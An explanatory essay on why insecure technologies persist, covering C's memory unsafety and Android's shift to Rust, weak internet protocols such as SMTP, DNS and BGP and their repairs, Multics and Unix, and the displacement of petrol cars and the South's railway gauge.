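A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells. Suppose a program sets aside ten cells for a user's name, and the next cell happens to record whether that user is an administrator. Someone then enters a name of eleven letters. If the program copies the name without checking its length, the eleventh letter lands in the neighbouring cell and changes the record. This is a buffer overflow. An attacker who chooses the extra letters carefully can change what the program does next, and in the worst case can make it run the attacker's own instructions. (Language models have a related weakness, because instructions and data reach them in the same stream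 of text.)

Another common memory error is use-after-free, in which a program gives up a piece of memory but keeps using its address. Another part of the program may have since stored something else there.

Microsoft (2019) defines memory safety as a property of languages in which every access to memory is well defined. If a program in a memory-safe language such as Java or Python tries to read the eleventh item in a list of ten, it stops with an error. Most of these languages have a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees memory only when the program can no longer use it. Garbage collection takes time and memory, so the languages used for the lowest layers of software, such as the core of an operating system, have usually not had one.

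In *The Development of the C Language*, Ritchie (1993) describes how he designed C at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. A C program treats an array, which is a row of values, as the address of its first value. To find a later value, it adds a number to that address. C doesn't check whether the result is still inside the array, because the address doesn't show where the array ends.

C took this approach from the earlier languages BCPL and B. BCPL stored the length of a piece of text in front of it. B put a special character at the end, partly because the small slot for the length limited how long the text could be, and partly because the designers found updating the count inconvenient. C kept the end marker, so programmers have to remember to check that text will fit before copying it.

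### Why C won

Ritchie and his colleague Ken Thompson had little computer memory to work with. Thompson began the Unix operating system on a machine with about 18 kilobytes, and the next machine had 24, half of which Unix itself took up. They occasionally considered implementing an established language such as Fortran or Algol 68, but thought the project hopelessly large for their resources. Ritchie recalls that type safety, which means checking that a program uses each value only in ways that suit its type, did not seem as important then as it did later.

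Safer languages already existed. Hoare's (1980) Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, describes an ALGOL 60 system that his British employer, Elliott Brothers, delivered in 1963. Whenever a program used an array, the system checked that the position was within the array's bounds. Years later, the company asked customers whether they wanted an option to switch off the checks so programs would run faster. They unanimously refused, because they knew how often out-of-bounds errors occurred in real use. Hoare noted "with fear and horror" that language designers and users still hadn't learned this lesson by 1980.

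The Elliott computers were small too, so Thompson and Ritchie could probably have included some checks. But they were writing an operating system, and C suited that first job well, as light water reactors suited submarines. Ritchie wanted a language that could describe the exact arrangement of bytes on a disk. Early Pascal, a stricter language from about the same time, had only fixed-size arrays, which programmers found restrictive.

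C then spread beyond that job. In 1973 its designers rewrote the core of Unix in C. According to the Bell Labs paper *Portability of C Programs*, moving programs between computers had not been an explicit goal of C's design. It turned out to be fairly easy, and became easier when Steve Johnson wrote a compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) that others could adapt to new computers. Unix could then run on machines from many manufacturers, and each new Unix machine brought C more programmers. At the start of the 1980s nearly every C compiler derived from Johnson's, but by 1985 there were many independent ones.

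Ritchie thought the success of Unix was the most important reason for the success of C. He also credited the language itself, which was efficient enough to replace instructions that programmers wrote by hand for each machine, and small enough to learn and compile easily.

### What holds C in place

Existing programs began to constrain C when it had very few users. Ritchie kept one confusing rule about the order of operations because changing it would have made programs harder to convert from B. He later regretted this, because programmers still easily forget the brackets the rule requires. In 1981 another computer scientist, Sethi, observed that moving a single symbol would simplify many complicated declarations, but by then it was too late to change the syntax. The committee that standardised C between 1983 and 1989 agreed that a new way of declaring functions was better, but thought it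 was not feasible to ban the old one, so the standard allowed both.

Today there are billions of lines of C and C++. David's three conditions for the keyboard apply here too. Programs in different languages usually communicate through interfaces that follow C's conventions, so a company that rewrites one part in another language still has to make it work with the rest. C++ also benefits from decades of work on its compilers and tools. Microsoft's *What if we could eliminate an entire class of vulnerabilities* (2019) calls it "blisteringly fast" and mature, and says it runs almost everywhere. Programmers who have spent years learning to avoid the pitfalls of C++ lose some of the benefit of that training when they switch.

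Another reason is that most of the harm from a memory error falls on users. A company that switched to a safer language would have to pay for retraining and slower programs, while the break-ins mostly hurt others, such as hospitals and phone owners. Buyers can rarely tell which language a product uses, so they can't easily reward a safer choice. Hoare said that any respectable branch of engineering would long ago have made it illegal to omit such elementary precautions. Large companies bear part of the cost because they have to repair flaws and distribute the updates, which may be why Google and Microsoft took an early interest in changing languages.

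Staying with C was defensible for operating systems for a long time. Before Rust's first stable release in 2015, programmers who needed C's speed and control had few safe alternatives. The main one was Ada, which was most common in defence and aviation. The case for C was much weaker for ordinary applications that could have run well enough with a garbage collector. Writing those in C comes closer to what Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree path dependence, an error that people could have remedied. But part of the cause was that users bore the harm from memory errors, which would have been a problem even without lock-in.

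### The size of the problem

Microsoft has examined every reported vulnerability in its products since 2004. It says memory errors cause about 70 percent of those it adds each year to the public catalogue of known flaws. The share stayed high despite code reviews, training and error-finding tools, some of which take a month or two to learn.

Chromium's *Memory safety* gives almost the same figure for the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. Of 912 security bugs since 2015 that the Chromium team had rated high or critical, around 70 percent were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free bugs. Checks on array positions like the ones in Hoare's ALGOL system would therefore have prevented at most half of these memory errors.

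Both organisations write a great deal of C and C++, so the share would be lower at a company that mostly uses Java. But memory errors tend to be more severe than other flaws. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports that they made up 36 percent of Android's vulnerabilities that year, but 86 percent of the critical ones and 89 percent of those attackers could exploit remotely.

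Chromium's engineers had tried to contain these errors by dividing the browser into separate processes with limited powers, so that an attacker who takes over one gains little. But each process uses memory, and on a phone the extra processes force other apps to close. The team concluded that it was reaching the limits of this approach and that preventing the bugs would take fewer resources than containing them.

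### How Google changed Android

Around 2019 the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages. It used Java and Kotlin where it could, and from Android 12 it added Rust for parts that would otherwise have needed C or C++. Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* quotes Google's security engineers as seeing "no realistic path" to rigorous memory safety for C++.

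Rust manages memory without a garbage collector. Its compiler works out which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory, and rejects code that might use the memory after giving it up. Rust programs also check array positions as they run. Some work, such as controlling hardware, requires operations that the compiler can't verify. Programmers have to put these in blocks marked "unsafe", which reviewers can examine closely. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

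Google kept its old C and C++ code and only fixed bugs in it. The results since then come mostly from Google's own reports. *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13*, on the Linux news site LWN, quotes the shares for 2019 and 2022. Google (2024) gives the 2024 figures, and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, gives the latest share.

| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory errors |
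|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2020 | More than half | Not given |
| 2021 | More than half | Not given |
| 2022 | 35% | 85 |
| 2023 | Between 24% and 35% | Slightly more than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36 (projected from 27 by September) |
| 2025 | Below 20% | Not given |

The share of vulnerabilities that are memory errors could mislead on its own, because it also falls when other kinds of flaw become more common. The shares and numbers together imply that Android's other vulnerabilities did increase at first, from about 70 in 2019 to nearly 160 in 2022, before falling to about 115 in 2024. But the number of memory errors fell by more than four-fifths in five years, and Google found that the remaining flaws were generally less severe.

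Google acknowledged in 2022 that a correlation does not prove the change of language was the cause. It had also improved its tools for finding and blocking memory errors in C and C++. However, other projects had adopted those tools without a major shift in their vulnerabilities, so the change of language is the more likely explanation.

### Why changing only the new code works

Most of the code in Android was still unsafe in 2024, so it may seem odd that the errors fell so quickly. The reason is that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code, and people find and fix them over time. If a vulnerability lasts λ years on average, the share left after t years is

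e^(−t/λ).

Vulnerabilities in Android and Chromium have an average lifetime of about 2.5 years. With exponential decay, e^(−2) of them, or about 14 percent, remain after five years, so new code has 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. Lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues give a smaller ratio, 3.4.

Suppose a company adds 100 memory errors a year to its products and also finds 100 a year. If it stops adding them, the rate at which it finds them will fall to about 67 a year after one year, 45 after two and 14 after five, even if it rewrites none of its old code. Replacing a million lines of five-year-old C would remove only about a seventh as many errors as the company would avoid by writing its next million lines in a safe language.

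A company can't switch to safe languages abruptly. Google simulated a code base that doubles every six years, with new code moving to safe languages over ten years. In the simulation, the number of memory errors still dropped considerably by the final year, even though the amount of unsafe code had grown.

The weak point in this reasoning is that researchers can only measure the lifetimes of flaws that someone has found. Old code may contain others that nobody has searched hard enough to find. A tool that searched old code much more thoroughly than people have would probably find more errors than the formula predicts.

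Google can leave its old code alone only if new code works with it easily. It therefore concentrated on tools that let Rust and C++ call each other safely, and gave the Rust Foundation a million dollars. Google can put a Rust component next to a C++ one, whereas a railway company that changes its gauge needs neighbouring railways to change too.

The first large comparison of Rust with C and C++ strongly favours Rust. According to Vander Stoep, Google has found one potential memory error in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. The error was inside an unsafe block, and Google fixed it before release. That is 0.2 errors per million lines, compared with a historical density of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. One error is too few for a precise estimate, but even if Google had found only one in ten of the errors in its Rust code, the density would still be about 500 times lower.

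Rust also seems to have saved work. Google's programmers spent about 25 percent less time reviewing Rust changes than C++ changes, and rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google did not assign programmers or tasks to the languages at random, so some of the difference may come from who chose Rust and what they used it for. Vander Stoep suspects that growing experience with Rust explains the big improvement in review times between 2023 and 2024. If so, learning by using has helped the newer language. In the first three quarters of 2025, the Android team's code grew by slightly more lines of Rust than of C++.

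### Government guidance

The US government recommends much the same policy. *Product Security Bad Practices*, by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, calls it dangerous to start a new product line for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a safe alternative is readily available. For existing products, it asks manufacturers to publish a plan for reducing memory errors. TechRepublic's *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026* reports that the agencies first set a deadline of 1 January 2026 for these plans.

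In June 2025 CISA and the National Security Agency published a joint guide to reducing memory-related vulnerabilities. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes memory-safe languages as "the most comprehensive mitigation" for these flaws. But according to ITPro's *Want to build more secure software*, the agencies also accept that other languages "remain practical necessities" in some places, for instance where companies depend on old systems or other people's libraries.

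This advice fits the Android evidence because it focuses on new products and does not require companies to rewrite all their existing code. But CISA (2025) describes its list of bad practices as voluntary. A manufacturer that ignores it still passes most of the harm from memory errors on to users, so the guidance probably matters most to companies that sell to the government or were already considering a change.

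### Protection in hardware

Processors can also catch memory errors in existing C programs. Chromium's engineers list one method, Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), among their options. Each small block of memory gets one of 16 tags, and the addresses that point to it carry the same tag. If a program uses an address with the wrong tag, the processor can stop it. Unrelated blocks sometimes have the same tag, so with random tags about one stray access in 16 goes unnoticed.

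CHERI, a design by the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, is stricter. Each address also records where the memory the program may use through it begins and ends. The processor checks these limits at every use, and a program cannot forge an address or widen its limits. In the earlier example, the processor would stop the program at the eleventh letter, before the administrator record changed. Preventing use-after-free errors requires an additional mechanism that cancels old addresses.

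CHERI's developers have adapted millions of lines of existing C and C++ by changing fewer than one line in a thousand, which is far less work than a rewrite. But the protected addresses take up twice as much memory, and the software needs a new kind of processor. Arm has built a prototype called Morello, but chipmakers have little reason to mass-produce such processors until customers ask for them, which customers are unlikely to do while their software doesn't use the protection. If hardware protection spreads, it could prolong the use of C by reducing the benefit of switching to Rust.

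### Rewriting old code with AI

Rewriting C code in a safe language takes a lot of work, mainly because C leaves out information that the safe language needs. A C function may receive the address of an array without any record of how long the array is or which part of the program should free the memory. The translator has to work this out from the rest of the program. Simple automatic translators skip this step and produce Rust full of unsafe blocks, which keeps most of the original risk of memory errors.

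AI systems that write code may be able to infer the missing information. In 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called TRACTOR to translate C into Rust automatically. In February 2026 Andreas Kling, who leads the independent browser project Ladybird, reported using AI coding agents to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ into Rust. He produced about 25,000 lines in about two weeks, which he thought would have taken him several months by hand. He directed the agents in many small steps and checked that the new code gave exactly the same output as the old.

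If the same work takes six months by hand, a system of ten million lines would take one programmer 200 years, or about 15 years at Kling's speed with AI. The 15-year estimate is probably too optimistic for most software, because a JavaScript engine has extensive tests and Kling knew the code well. Many old systems have few tests, and the people who wrote them have left.

A rewrite also replaces old code, whose mistakes people have had years to find, with new code. Rust prevents most memory errors but not mistakes in a program's logic, and translating a program can introduce new ones. Cheaper rewriting is therefore most useful for old code that handles data from untrusted sources, where a remaining memory error does the most harm. By late 2025, Chromium's engineers had already replaced such code with Rust versions for reading PNG images, web fonts and JSON, a common data format.

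## Why were the internet and common operating systems built with weak security?

A mail program written entirely in Rust would still accept a message with a false sender address, because the weakness is in the protocols, the rules that computers follow when they communicate. The internet's designers wrote these rules for a small network whose members mostly knew one another, and billions of people now depend on them. Unix and its successors have a similar history, except that a system with much stronger security already existed when Unix's designers began work.

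### What the internet's designers wanted

DARPA began developing the internet's core protocols in the early 1970s. David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who worked on them, later recorded what they were for. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, named the fundamental goal as connecting existing networks, and then ranked seven further goals:

1. Communication continues when networks or gateways (the machines that link networks, now called routers) fail.
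2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It accommodates many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts of it.
5. It is cost-effective.
6. Attaching a computer takes little effort.
7. Operators can account for the resources that people use.

Security is not on the list. Clark stressed that the order mattered. Survival came first and accounting last because a military network has to survive in wartime. He thought a commercial network would have reversed them. In comments on the paper when he republished it in 2013, he noted that he had discussed survival without even hinting that someone might cause a failure on purpose. He found this odd, since security was an important concern by the early 1990s. His own list of requirements for a new network, from about 2008, put security first.

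Designing the internet to survive failures also made abuse harder to stop. If a gateway kept records of each conversation, losing the gateway would end the conversation, so the designers kept these records only on the computers at either end. This requires more trust in those computers. Clark added in 2013 that the network has few ways to control one that misbehaves, because the gateways have no records to check it against.

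### Three protocols that accept unverified claims

Email still uses the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. The sending computer supplies the sender's address, and the original protocol gives the receiving computer no way to check it. Anyone can therefore forge the address, just as anyone can write a false return address on a letter. In 1982 most of the connected computers belonged to universities, government laboratories and military contractors, whose administrators could often trace a forged message to its sender.

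The Domain Name System (DNS), from 1983, turns a name such as example.org into a numerical address. A user's computer asks a server called a resolver, which gets the answer from other servers and keeps a copy for the next person who asks. The original protocol does not sign answers, so the resolver accepts the first reply that seems to match its question. An attacker whose forged reply arrives first can send everyone who uses that resolver to the wrong computer. A researcher reported this attack, known as cache poisoning, in 1990, according to Geoff Huston's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (APNIC, 2024).

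The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), from 1989, directs traffic between networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and they pass the announcement on. If two announcements cover the same address, routers prefer the one for the smaller block. The protocol does not check whether a network has any right to the addresses it announces. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a small block of YouTube's addresses, and its upstream provider passed the announcement on to the rest of the world. IPinfo, a company that sells data about internet addresses, reports in *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* that YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan for roughly two hours.

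Engineers were less naive about routing than about email. Clark wrote in 1988 that gateways exchanged routes even though their managers did not completely trust each other. But operators had to set any limits by hand, which he considered error-prone.

### Signed routing records

In 2006 the IETF, which writes internet standards, began work on a repair, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), and the address registries began issuing its certificates in 2011. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which networks may announce it, and other networks reject announcements that conflict with these records.

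If a share s of routes have signed records and a share f of networks check them, the checks cover roughly s × f of the possible cases, or 0.25 percent when both shares are 5 percent. Neither the first holder to sign nor the first network to check gains anything, because each depends on the other. The benefit to later adopters grows as more of the other group takes part. These increasing returns to adoption work against the safer system at the start.

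Signing routes has spread faster than checking them. Madory's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) reported that on 1 May 2024 signed records covered a majority of routes for the first time in IPv4, the older of the internet's two address formats. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports coverage of 60.3 percent for February 2026, but only 26.6 percent of the points from which APNIC tested the network were protected from routes that failed the check. Operators sign first because signing is easy and carries little risk, whereas a network that starts rejecting routes may cut off legitimate traffic by mistake.

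Multiplying the February figures gives 16 percent, but the real protection seems much better. IPinfo counted how many of its observation points around the world received each route. A typical route with a valid record reached 596 of them, and a typical route that failed the check reached two. The formula treats all networks alike, but when a large network that carries other networks' traffic rejects a route, it also protects the networks behind it. Some of the rejected routes were probably local mistakes that would not have spread far anyway.

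There is also some evidence that hijacks have become rarer. CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026) reports that, according to the security company Curator, 38.2 percent fewer networks announced other networks' addresses in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The number that leaked routes, passing on routes they should have kept to themselves, fell by only 6.4 percent. RPKI records do not prevent leaks, so the difference is roughly what one would expect if the records were working. However, this is one company's count, and it does not rule out other causes.

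By 28 September 2026, valid records covered 68 percent of IPv4 routes and 79 percent of routes in the newer IPv6 format, according to IPinfo. Much of the latest progress came from a single decision by China's national registry, which published records for the country's main internet providers between April and July 2026. This raised coverage there from 4 to 81 percent, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. Measured by addresses instead of routes, world coverage rose by 11.9 percentage points in a year, but by only 5.2 points outside China, according to IPinfo. About a quarter of the addresses still without protection belong to the US Department of Defense, DARPA's parent. Most of that space carries no services, and the department announces it to watch for misuse.

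The repair also has gaps. On 28 August 2026 attackers announced a block of 256 addresses belonging to Hetzner, a hosting company, and falsely listed Hetzner's network as the source. Hetzner's record covered a block 256 times larger and permitted announcements of smaller pieces, so the forged route passed the check. The attackers then sent a malicious update to users of Virtualizor, a program for managing servers. IPinfo found that 16.2 percent of the IPv4 routes with records are similarly exposed.

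### Why DNSSEC stalled and web encryption spread

DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS answers, also depends on two groups: domain owners have to sign their records, and resolvers have to check the signatures. The IETF published the first standard in January 1997. Huston estimated in 2024 that a third of users relied on resolvers that checked, while 3.2 percent of the queries to one large resolver were for signed names. Multiplying the two gave him about 1 percent. Research by Barbara Jantzen and Peter Thomassen, cited by the internet industry site CircleID, found validation at 36 percent and signed domains at 7 percent in 2025.

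A resolver that checks signatures protects only its own users, so DNSSEC doesn't get the kind of help that large networks give RPKI. Its design has also put people off. Lewis (2024), a member of the original team, explains in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* that in the 1990s the team did not trust computers on the network to keep signing keys secret, so servers had to prepare every answer in advance. This made responses larger and made it complicated to prove that a name does not exist. The team also expected signing to spread upwards from individual domains, but by some estimates over 90 percent of top-level zones are signed, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those further down.

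Payment helps in some places. CircleID (2023) reports that about 60 percent of Dutch domains had DNSSEC, apparently because of incentives that included money. But Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other owners of the most heavily used domains had not signed them when Huston wrote.

Web encryption addresses a related problem by checking the site's identity rather than its address. The browser company Netscape released its Secure Sockets Layer in 1995, and the IETF later took it over as Transport Layer Security (TLS). A site must show the browser a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust. If a false DNS answer leads to a fake site, the browser shows a warning.

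Netscape made both browsers and server software, so a shop that bought a certificate in 1996 could use it immediately with customers who had Netscape's browser. Huston argues that a website bears the burden of TLS and also gets the benefit, whereas DNSSEC burdens many third parties who gain little. An application usually cannot tell whether anyone has checked a DNS answer, so it has to do its own checks.

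| Repair | First available | Who has to act | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPKI | 2011 | Address holders sign, other networks check | 68% of IPv4 routes have valid records (September 2026) |
| DNSSEC | 1997 | Domain owners and every zone above them sign, resolvers check | 7% of domains signed, 36% validation (2025) |
| Web encryption | 1995 | Websites get certificates, browsers check | Over 97% of web requests at one large provider (2024) |

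Even web encryption took two decades to become normal. Firefox users did not load more encrypted pages than unencrypted ones until early 2017, after the non-profit Let's Encrypt had begun giving certificates away. Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages "not secure" in 2018. A few browser makers could put pressure on every website, but nobody has similar power over domain owners. Google and Yahoo have also put pressure on bulk email senders by requiring them to authenticate their messages since 2024, and few of these senders can do without Google's and Yahoo's users.

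TLS has itself become hard to replace. In 2012 the IETF published a way for a site to put its encryption key in a signed DNS record, without a certificate authority. Huston thinks this could have beaten the certificate system if proposed in the mid-1990s, but by 2021 switching seemed too difficult. The certificate system still depends on the older protocols, because an authority usually checks that an applicant controls a domain by looking something up over the network. The attackers who hijacked Hetzner's addresses used the diverted traffic to obtain a genuine certificate.

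### Multics and Unix

MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric began the Multics operating system in 1965. They wanted it to work like a public utility, with many customers sharing one large computer. Security was a main goal from the beginning because these customers might have conflicting interests, and MIT had learned from an earlier shared system that users needed protection from each other. Karger and Schell (2002) argue in *Thirty Years Later* that Multics was more secure than the systems on sale when they wrote, partly because its programming language and hardware made buffer overflows rare.

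In the early 1970s, as US Air Force officers, Karger and Schell tested whether Multics could safely hold secret and top-secret files on the same machine. They found ways past its controls and planted a hidden entrance in the developers' copy of the system. The manufacturer, by then Honeywell, unknowingly shipped the entrance to the Pentagon. They hinted at it in their 1974 report, but nobody found it until about a year later. They concluded that Multics was good enough for an environment with few enemies, but that for an open environment it would have to be rebuilt around a small core whose correctness people could verify. The Air Force stopped funding that work in 1976.

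Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie had worked on Multics before Bell Labs left the project in 1969. Unix adopted many Multics concepts but could not adopt everything. In 1973 the most privileged part of Multics occupied 628 kilobytes, about 26 times the entire memory of the second machine that ran Unix. Multics eventually ran at about 80 sites, the last of which closed in 2000. Unix spread far more widely, and Linux, Android and Apple's systems all follow its design.

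Karger and Schell blame the weak security of later systems partly on developers' mistaken belief that small, single-user computers did not need much protection. The internet then connected those computers to everybody. Vendors say that buyers will not pay for strong security, while customers say that no mainstream vendor has ever offered it. Schell's company sold the kind of secure core he was recommending, so he had an interest in the argument, though the history does not depend on his product. Some of Multics's protections have since returned. For example, blocking data from being run as instructions became common in processors and operating systems in the mid-2000s, about three decades after Multics did it.

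### Programs with all their user's powers

Unix protects users from each other but does little to protect them from their own programs. A program can normally do anything that the person who started it is allowed to do. A card game can read its player's tax records and send them to a stranger, although it needs neither the records nor the network. Computer scientists call this ambient authority. It was tolerable when the users of a shared machine ran programs that they or their colleagues had written, but it is much more dangerous on a personal computer, where nearly all the programs come from strangers.

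Ambient authority can also cause a program with no malicious code to do damage. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that was allowed to write in a protected folder, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. A customer asked the compiler to save some output and gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the bills because its permission covered everything in the folder.

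Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT proposed the alternative, capabilities, in 1966, before Unix existed. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and gives the right to use it. A program's only initial powers are the capabilities it is given. The card game would receive capabilities for its window and its score file, and would have no way to request the tax records. Hardy's customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing file. CHERI's protected addresses apply the same idea to pieces of memory.

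Existing programs expect to open any file by its name, so moving an established system to capabilities means changing most of its software. The approach has therefore survived mainly in research and specialised systems. Phones got part of the benefit in another way. Android runs each app as if it were a separate Unix user, so the old barrier between users now separates apps. This was feasible because Android started with hardly any existing apps that the design could break.

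### Were the original choices mistakes?

The internet's designers had good reasons for most of their choices. Clark says they tolerated the danger from badly built computers because the first experiments involved only a few kinds, which they could control. The equipment was also too slow for better protection. In the mid-1970s engineers rejected variable-length addresses because routers would have struggled to read them at full speed, and checking a cryptographic signature on every packet would have taken far more computation.

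An internet with stricter security might also have failed to spread. Clark writes that attaching a computer was already somewhat harder than in other designs, and that programmers at first found the task daunting. Requiring every computer to prove its identity would have made it harder still. The limited adoption of Multics and DNSSEC fits this argument, although both had other problems, such as Multics's cost. Nobody can rerun history with a more secure protocol, so the claim is as hard to test as claims about reactors that nobody built.

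The defence is weaker for the 1990s. Researchers knew about cache poisoning in 1990, when the internet had roughly 300,000 computers. By 1997, when the DNSSEC standard offered a remedy, there were more than 16 million, and the chance to change DNS easily had mostly passed.

"Build security in from the start" is therefore good advice only for threats that designers can foresee. Multics's designers had seen users interfere with each other, and even they did not stop the Air Force team. Designers can settle early what everyone must share, such as how to prove who owns an address, because changing it later requires many parties to act together. Protections that one party can add for its own benefit can wait. Web encryption arrived twelve years after the ARPANET adopted the internet protocols, and it now covers nearly all web traffic.

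It also matters whether every customer receives the protection. Honeywell shipped the security enhancements that the Air Force had prompted to all Multics customers, so application developers had to make their software work under the stricter rules. Other manufacturers sold similar enhancements as an option, and Karger and Schell found that many application developers for those systems did not know the option existed.

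## How have entrenched technologies been displaced?

Entrenched technologies have usually lost their position because conditions around them changed, their users agreed to switch together, a device connected them to a rival, or the rival improved in a small market that the incumbent served badly. The American South changed the gauge of its railways in two days, whereas the electric car took about a century to come back, and most cars still run on petrol. Encryption, by contrast, spread across the web without replacing the older protocols beneath it.

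### Petrol cars and the return of the electric car

In the 1890s steam, electric and petrol engines competed to power the first cars. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, describe the three as equal contenders in the American industry of 1900. Their Scientific American article, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, puts petrol's share of production at only 20 percent, so it may have been the smallest of the three, but ten years later it dominated.

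Taalbi and Nielsen studied data on more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942 and found that electric cars lost to petrol cars mainly because few places outside the cities had electricity, whereas a shop anywhere could sell petrol in cans. The usual explanation is that electric cars were more expensive and worse. They did cost more, but not in relation to their performance, and in the 1910s they could go about 90 miles on a charge. Private utilities found it unprofitable to supply households, and in the early 1930s most American homes still had a poor electricity supply or none. Federal loans for rural power lines came only with the New Deal, some twenty years after the car industry had settled on petrol.

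Taalbi and Nielsen then simulated an America in which the grid had spread at the same pace but 15 or 20 years earlier. Bakker (2021) reports in *Infrastructure killed the electric car* that with a 20-year head start, electric cars might have reached 68 to 79 percent of the market. Taalbi and Nielsen think a divided market is the most plausible result, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars in the countryside and for touring. The simulation assumes that manufacturers would have responded to an earlier grid much as they responded to the real one. Someone would also have had to pay for power lines that the utilities didn't want to build. Better roads between towns would still have favoured cars that could go further than a battery allowed.

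If Taalbi and Nielsen are right, manufacturers responded sensibly to the obvious limits of the electricity grid, but the result still depended on the order of events, because the car industry developed before the grid did. This account differs from Page's view that petrol was bound to win and from Arthur's view that a small early lead decided the matter.

Electric cars did not return when the grid reached most homes. By then petrol cars were cheaply mass-produced, mechanics and filling stations were widespread, and the electric starter had replaced the hand crank. Removing the original obstacle was no longer enough, much as a late subsidy is not enough in Arthur's model.

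Electric cars returned after batteries had improved greatly and governments had begun to tax or restrict exhaust emissions. According to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), people bought more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, a quarter of all new cars. About a third of these were plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine. The IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) forecasts that the share will reach 29 percent in 2026, partly because war in the Middle East has made fuel prices volatile. Sales of conventional petrol and diesel cars peaked in 2017, according to the IEA.

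| Market | Electric share of new cars, 2025 | Electric share of all cars on the road |
|---|---|---|
| World | 25% | About 5% |
| Norway | About 97% | More than a third |
| China | Almost 55% | About 13% |
| Europe | 28% | About 5% |
| United States | Just under 10% | Not given |

The second column lags far behind the first because cars last a long time. Taalbi and Nielsen estimate that a new petrol car stays on the road for 20 years. If a twentieth of the fleet is replaced each year, a 25 percent share of sales converts only 1.25 percent of the fleet a year.

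Electric cars now depend on chargers as they depended on the grid in 1900. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022) covers 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017, including some that did not yet have a charging station. A summary by the MIT Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research reports that the first stations had a lasting and growing effect on electric car sales, and that later ones added less as the network grew. Building new stations raised sales more than adding sockets to existing ones, because drivers worry about running out of charge between stations. Public money for chargers therefore seems to raise sales most when the network is new.

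Electric cars still depend heavily on policy in some countries. American tax credits ended after September 2025, and sales in the last quarter of that year were 45 percent lower than a year earlier. In Canada the electric share of new cars fell from nearly 17 percent to 11 percent after a rebate ended. PwC counted 29 percent fewer registrations of fully electric cars in the United States in the first nine months of 2026, according to WAM's *Global electric vehicle registrations hit record 11 million* (2026). Elsewhere electric cars have begun to benefit from increasing returns. Chinese manufacturers' large output has made their cars cheap enough to spread quickly in countries such as Nepal, which adopted the technology late.

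### The South changes its railway gauge

Most railways in the American South used a gauge of 5 feet. By the early 1880s nearly all other American lines had settled on Stephenson's 4 feet 8½ inches or a gauge close enough to share trains. In the 1850s, a change of gauge delayed goods by a full day while workers moved them between trains (Gross, 2019, *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*).

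A Southern railway had little reason to convert alone. A line at the region's northern edge would only have moved the break in gauge from one end of its track to the other, and a line in the interior would have cut itself off from its neighbours. But two large lines connecting the South with the Midwest converted in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors.

Most of the big Southern carriers belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which they had formed in 1875 after a series of price wars. At its convention in July 1885, the members decided to convert the following year, and in February 1886 they committed themselves to 31 May and 1 June. They chose a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches to match the Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection. This was half an inch wider than standard gauge, but trains could still run through.

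Crews did much of the work beforehand, pulling about two of every three spikes on the inside of the rail they were going to move and driving new spikes three inches further in. On the day of the change, gangs of about 25 men pulled the remaining spikes, pushed the rail over and fastened it, with each gang covering about eight miles of track. Within 36 hours, the railways had converted 13,000 miles.

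An engineer's paper from the following year, reprinted in Scientific American Supplement as *The Change Of Gauge Of Southern Railroads In 1886*, puts the cost of converting 14,500 miles of track, 1,800 locomotives and 45,000 cars at about $1.33 million. Track labour on the day of the change cost about $140,000, roughly a tenth of that. The total leaves out the many new locomotives that railways bought because the old ones weren't worth converting. The companies had agreed to charge $3 for converting each other's stranded cars, or $5 if the axles needed turning, according to Scientific American Supplement.

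The share of Southern track that could take standard trains rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887. Gross compared freight on 52 routes from Northern ports before and after the conversion. The railways' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 percent on the shorter routes, at the expense of steamships, but hardly changed on the longest. Total freight grew no faster on the routes that benefited most, and the cartel kept its rates almost the same, so shippers got better service but no lower prices. One railway spent about 1.6 times as much on the conversion as breaks in gauge had directly cost it each year, so it could expect to recover the money in less than two years.

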